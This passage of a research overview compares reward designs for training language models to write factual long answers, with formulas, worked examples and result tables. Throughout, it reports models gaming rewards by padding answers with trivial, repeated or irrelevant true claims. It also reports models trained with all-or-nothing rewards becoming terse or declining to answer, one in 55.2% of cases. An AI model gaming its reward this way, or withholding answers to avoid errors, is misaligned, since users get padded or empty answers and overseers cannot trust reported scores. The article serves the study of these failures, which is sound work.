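Huang and Chen also mixed in general training data about which answers people prefer. Without it, the model often became repetitive, and after one round its F1@100 was 61.3, slightly below the untrained model's. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* retrained Gemma without this data, F1@100 fell by 2.6 points, compared with the published gain of 24.8. However, Huang and Chen's released checkpoint beat its base model by 2.7 points. The general data therefore seems essential to the result, possibly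 because it discourages the repetition that the F1@100 label allows.

### KLCF: a checklist of facts

A checklist replaces the target number with specific facts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* builds one for each training question, in four steps:

1. The untrained model answers the question eight times.
2. A smaller model extracts the claims from all eight answers.
3. A checker compares each claim with ten passages from Wikipedia and labels it supported, refuted or undecided.
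4. A language model takes the supported claims, removes duplicates and keeps only those that are essential to the question.

For the 14B model, this reduced an average of 38 supported claims per question to 11 checklist items. Each item had already appeared in the model's output at least once. The aim is to get the model to include more of the facts it has already learned, without teaching it new ones.

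During training, another model compares each answer with the checklist and marks every item as consistent, contradictory or missing. Two parts of the reward come from these labels:

checklist recall = consistent / (consistent + contradictory + missing)

checklist precision = consistent / (consistent + contradictory)

Trivial or repeated claims don't raise recall, as with other lists of reference facts. They don't raise checklist precision either, because its denominator is a count of checklist items rather than of the answer's claims.

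The checklist can't catch a false claim about something it doesn't cover, so KLCF adds a truthfulness score. A model trained on the claims from step 3 estimates how likely each claim in the answer is to be true, and the score is the average of these estimates. The best-balanced version of the reward was

reward = ¼ checklist recall + ¼ checklist precision + ½ truthfulness

plus small terms for general quality, format and length.

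Padding can still raise the truthfulness score, because the score is an average over all claims. Suppose an answer has 20 claims with an average estimate of 0.70. Adding 20 trivial claims rated 0.98 raises the average to 0.84 and the reward by 0.07. If the answer had covered six of 11 checklist items and contradicted one, covering another would raise these two checklist terms by only about 0.03. The length penalty limits padding, but it starts only at 850 tokens (word pieces). Above that, 20 trivial claims of ten tokens each would lower the reward by about 0.17, which is more than they add. Responses settled at around 700 tokens during training, where the penalty does not apply.

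These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B, trained without earlier instruction tuning. Recall is based on a target of 64 supported claims, and the win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Reward | FActScore, biographies | Precision, LongFact | Recall, LongFact | Win rate, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.8% | 68.5% | 61.4% | – |
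| FActScore | 54.8% | 69.0% | 63.4% | 54.7% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 67.2% | 72.9% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 79.3% | 63.3% | 36.8% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 61.2% | 70.4% | 77.6% | 94.6% |

The truthfulness score alone gave the highest precision but the lowest win rate. On a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, it also cut recall from 66.1% to 36.9%. The checklist alone improved recall but slightly lowered precision on LongFact. Combining the score and the checklist raised both precision and recall above the untrained model's, although precision on LongFact rose by only 2 points.

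This evaluation can't show whether the checklist prevented padding, because it measures recall by counting supported claims. In a separate comparison that started from an instruction-tuned model, training with a reward based on FActScore and the number of claims gave 65.2% recall on LongFact, and KLCF gave 66.8%. A test of how many distinct, important facts each model covered might have shown a larger difference.

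In a published answer about the lawyer Amal Clooney, the trained model corrected her birth date and the university where she took her second law degree. It also added the filler claim that her work "continues to inspire and influence legal practitioners and human rights advocates worldwide".

### Binary retrieval-augmented reward: no errors anywhere

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simpler reward. A language model reads the whole answer together with eight retrieved passages. The reward is

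r = 1 if the passages contradict nothing in the answer, and r = 0 otherwise

The checking model's instructions state that omissions are not errors. They also allow claims that the passages neither support nor contradict, so this reward is more lenient toward obscure facts than FActScore is.

With an all-or-nothing reward, as with OpenAI's error rates for whole answers, trivial truths can't make up for a false claim. If a new claim has chance q of passing, independently of the others, adding it multiplies the answer's chance of earning the reward by q. Since q is at most 1, padding can't raise that chance and may lower it. For example, if the checker wrongly rejects 1% of trivial truths, adding 20 of them reduces the chance by about 18%.

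This reward favors short answers, as does the all-or-nothing reward that Wang, Yang and colleagues tried in 2025. If each claim has a 95% chance of being correct, an answer with five claims is entirely correct 77% of the time, compared with 36% for an answer with 20 claims.

Training therefore also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model:

objective = expected reward − β × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the trained model's probabilities for answers differ from the original model's. β sets the strength of the penalty. At the exact optimum of this objective, any two answers with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had before training, so short correct answers gain no advantage over long correct ones.

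Suppose the original model writes long answers of 20 claims 90% of the time and short answers of five claims 10% of the time. If each claim has a 95% chance of being correct, about 81% of the error-free answers are long, so the trained model would still usually write long answers. If each claim has a 60% chance, fewer than 1% of the error-free answers are long, so the trained model would nearly always write short ones. In this ideal case, answers get shorter mainly where the model is unreliable.

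Real training doesn't reach this optimum, and the strength of the penalty, β, matters. In one test, Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the model wrote very short, uninformative answers when β was 0.001 but not when it was 0.003. They used 0.003 for Qwen3-4B and 0.001 for Qwen3-8B, so β may need tuning for each model. They also stopped training if the score on any general test, such as coding or following instructions, fell by more than 10%.

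The table compares this reward with a continuous one based on VeriScore. The error rates are shares of unsupported claims. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares answers with those of a reference model.

| Model and reward | Error rate, biographies | Error rate, WildHallucinations | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no training | 76.2% | 47.6% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
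| Qwen3-8B, binary | 45.8% | 29.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, no training | 81.9% | 50.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, VeriScore | 61.1% | 32.6% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, binary | 46.5% | 28.9% | 43.0% |

The binary reward gave lower error rates in every comparison, though the difference was tiny for the 8B model on WildHallucinations, where the gap in win rate is clearer. Chen, Asai and colleagues observed that models trained with VeriScore added irrelevant facts and wrote general, trivially true statements, as one would expect from the formula for precision.

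The 8B model's biographies became much shorter but lost little correct information. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell from 8.8 to 8.6.

The comparison between the two rewards isn't entirely even. The VeriScore run stopped after 1,000 steps because further training harmed other abilities, while training with the binary reward typically ran for 2,000. The description of the VeriScore reward also doesn't mention the relevance term that raised the win rate in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' experiments. A continuous reward might therefore avoid some of the drop in win rate.

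A binary reward isn't enough to prevent gaming. In another test, an answer received a reward of 1 if its VeriScore precision was at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and quality still fell. Under that rule, an answer with eight false claims passes if it also has at least eight true ones, so padding can still make up for errors.

The binary reward's main weakness is that it doesn't reward completeness. "Born in the 1970s" gets the same reward as a correct exact date and is less likely to be wrong, and "I don't know" gets full credit. When the instructions allowed this reply to short questions, the trained 8B model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in one set. Only the penalty for moving away from the original model helps preserve detail, and it can't preserve detail the original model never gave.

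### Shrinking and swelling in the same model

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, compared several rewards using the same model and questions. For each question, they had language models write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. Their all-or-nothing reward was stricter than the one above, because an answer failed if it contained an unsupported sentence, even one that nothing contradicted. The coverage reward gave up to 0.8 for required points and added credit for optional points only if the answer covered every required one.

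These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Reward | Answers with every sentence supported | Rubric coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| All-or-nothing support | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Support, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

The all-or-nothing reward nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers but reduced coverage. Coverage fell more for a second model, an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1, dropping from 36.4% to 16.3% as claims per answer fell from 19.4 to 8.6. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that correct claims hardly changed, but these results suggest that their finding may not hold for every model or definition of an error.

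Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effect. The number of claims more than doubled, while coverage rose by less than 9 points and fully supported answers became rare. The last row of the table shows results for the reward 0.5 × support + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 × relevance, which has no term for whether a sentence is needed. Training with it improved both support and coverage over the untrained model, but answers still contained over 50% more claims.

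### FORK: every sentence must be necessary and correct

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, address this swelling directly. The standard reward in rubric-based training is recall, the weighted share of rubric items that an answer satisfies:

recall = total weight of satisfied items / total weight of all items

Extra text rarely lowers this score and may satisfy another rubric item. In one example from their study, a model trained this way answered a question about allergies and coughing, signed off with "Stay well!", and then started answering again several times. Adding warnings to the rubric helps only if someone has anticipated the problem. In the training dataset, 90.2% of rubric items describe something that should be present and 8.6% describe something that should be absent.

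FORK adds a precision score based on units, which are roughly sentences. A grading model first finds the units that help satisfy each rubric item. Each item has one point of credit, so if K units address it, each receives 1/K. A unit that addresses several items receives the sum of its shares. The grading model then sets a threshold for the answer, and units with less credit than this count as unnecessary.

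Suppose a rubric has three items of equal weight: the answer should confirm that allergies can cause coughing, suggest a suitable medicine and explain when to see a doctor. The grader sets the threshold at 0.30.

| Unit in the answer | Credit | Counts toward precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Allergies can cause coughing | 0.33 | Yes |
| 2. An antihistamine may help | 1.00 | Yes |
| 3. See a doctor if the cough lasts over eight weeks | 1.00 | Yes |
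| 4. Coughing is something allergies can produce | 0.33 | No, repeats unit 1 |
| 5. So your allergies could be making you cough | 0.33 | No, repeats unit 1 |
| 6. Many people get coughs | 0 | No, below the threshold |

The first statement and its two repeats each get a credit of 0.33, so the credits alone can't separate them. A threshold of 0.5 would reject the original statement too. Under the published instructions, the grader solves this by removing any unit above the threshold that only repeats an earlier one, a step the paper's formula leaves out.

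A necessary unit must also be factually correct, so

precision = units that are both necessary and correct / all units

In the example, precision is 3/6. If unit 2 also gave a wrong dose, precision would fall to 2/6. The reward combines precision P and recall R:

reward = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

This is a weighted harmonic mean, and its β is unrelated to the earlier penalty. Setting β to 1 weights the two scores equally, and higher values give recall more weight. The answer above covers all three items, so with β = 1 it earns 0.67. Deleting units 4, 5 and 6 would raise the reward to 1.

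Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions from RubricHub. The table shows rubric scores on a RubricHub test set, and win rates against the untrained model on that set and on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. GPT-5.4 graded the answers.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate, RubricHub | Win rate, HealthBench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | – | 2,432 |
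| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 7.1% | 9,195 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 22.1% | 8,736 |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 71.6% | 3,584 |
| FORK, necessity judged directly | 33.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% | 63.4% | 4,312 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 74.1% | 3,533 |

Coverage-only training made answers almost four times as long and nearly halved their precision. FORK's answers were 2.6 times shorter than the coverage-only answers, and its recall was 3 points lower. Setting β to 1.25 brought FORK's recall back to 35.8%, with answers still 2.1 times shorter than the coverage-only ones.

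Compared with the original coverage reward, win rates rose from 3.1% to 68.0% and from 7.1% to 74.1%. The paper's abstract reports smaller gains over that reward, from 10.6% and 22.1%, but those starting figures belong to OnlineRubrics, a method that adds new rubric items during training.

A much simpler reward came close to FORK's win rates. It gave the model 1 point if the grader, considering coverage, necessity and correctness, preferred its answer to the untrained model's. FORK's advantage was clearer in recall, which was 5 points higher.

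FORK also mainly prevented damage to accuracy and brevity rather than improving them over the original model. On a scale from 1 to 7, factual correctness was 4.90 before training, 3.77 after coverage-only training and 4.81 with FORK. Conciseness was 5.58, 1.14 and 4.49, respectively. FORK's wins over the original model came with higher scores for completeness and safety.

The method depends heavily on the grader and the rubric. The grader's judgments of necessity correlated only 0.53 with those of stronger models, compared with 0.70 for its judgments of correctness. As with lists of reference facts, a true and useful fact that no rubric item covers counts against the answer.

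### How the four designs compare

The table shows what each reward does with four kinds of change to an answer, assuming that the graders work as intended.

| Design | Trivial truths | Repeated facts | Omitted facts | True but irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactAlign | Rewarded | Rewarded | Penalized only through the claim count | Rewarded |
| KLCF | No checklist credit, but can raise truthfulness | No checklist credit, but can raise truthfulness | Penalized if on the checklist | No checklist credit, but can raise truthfulness |
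| Binary reward | No gain | No gain | No penalty in the reward itself | No gain |
| FORK | Penalized | Penalized | Penalized if in the rubric | Penalized |

Of the four, only FORK penalizes all of these changes in its main formula, but it needs a good rubric for every training question. The binary reward needs only retrieved evidence, so it is easier to use on new questions, but only the penalty for moving away from the original model discourages omissions.

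No published study seems to have trained the same model with all four rewards. Ryu and colleagues compared FORK with other rubric-based methods and preference rewards, but not with KLCF or the binary reward. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* tested FactAlign against four other methods on one base model, but did not test any of the other designs in the table. Luo and colleagues used both the binary reward and a VeriScore reward with detail and relevance terms as baselines, so researchers have compared those two outside the original paper. Wang and colleagues' 2026 experiments come closest to a wider comparison but did not include a necessity reward.

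These experiments also didn't use Core, the filter for trivial and repeated claims. Scoring each trained model's answers with and without it would show how much of the gain in precision comes from padding. The studies used language models to judge the overall quality of answers, so human readers might rank the four designs differently.
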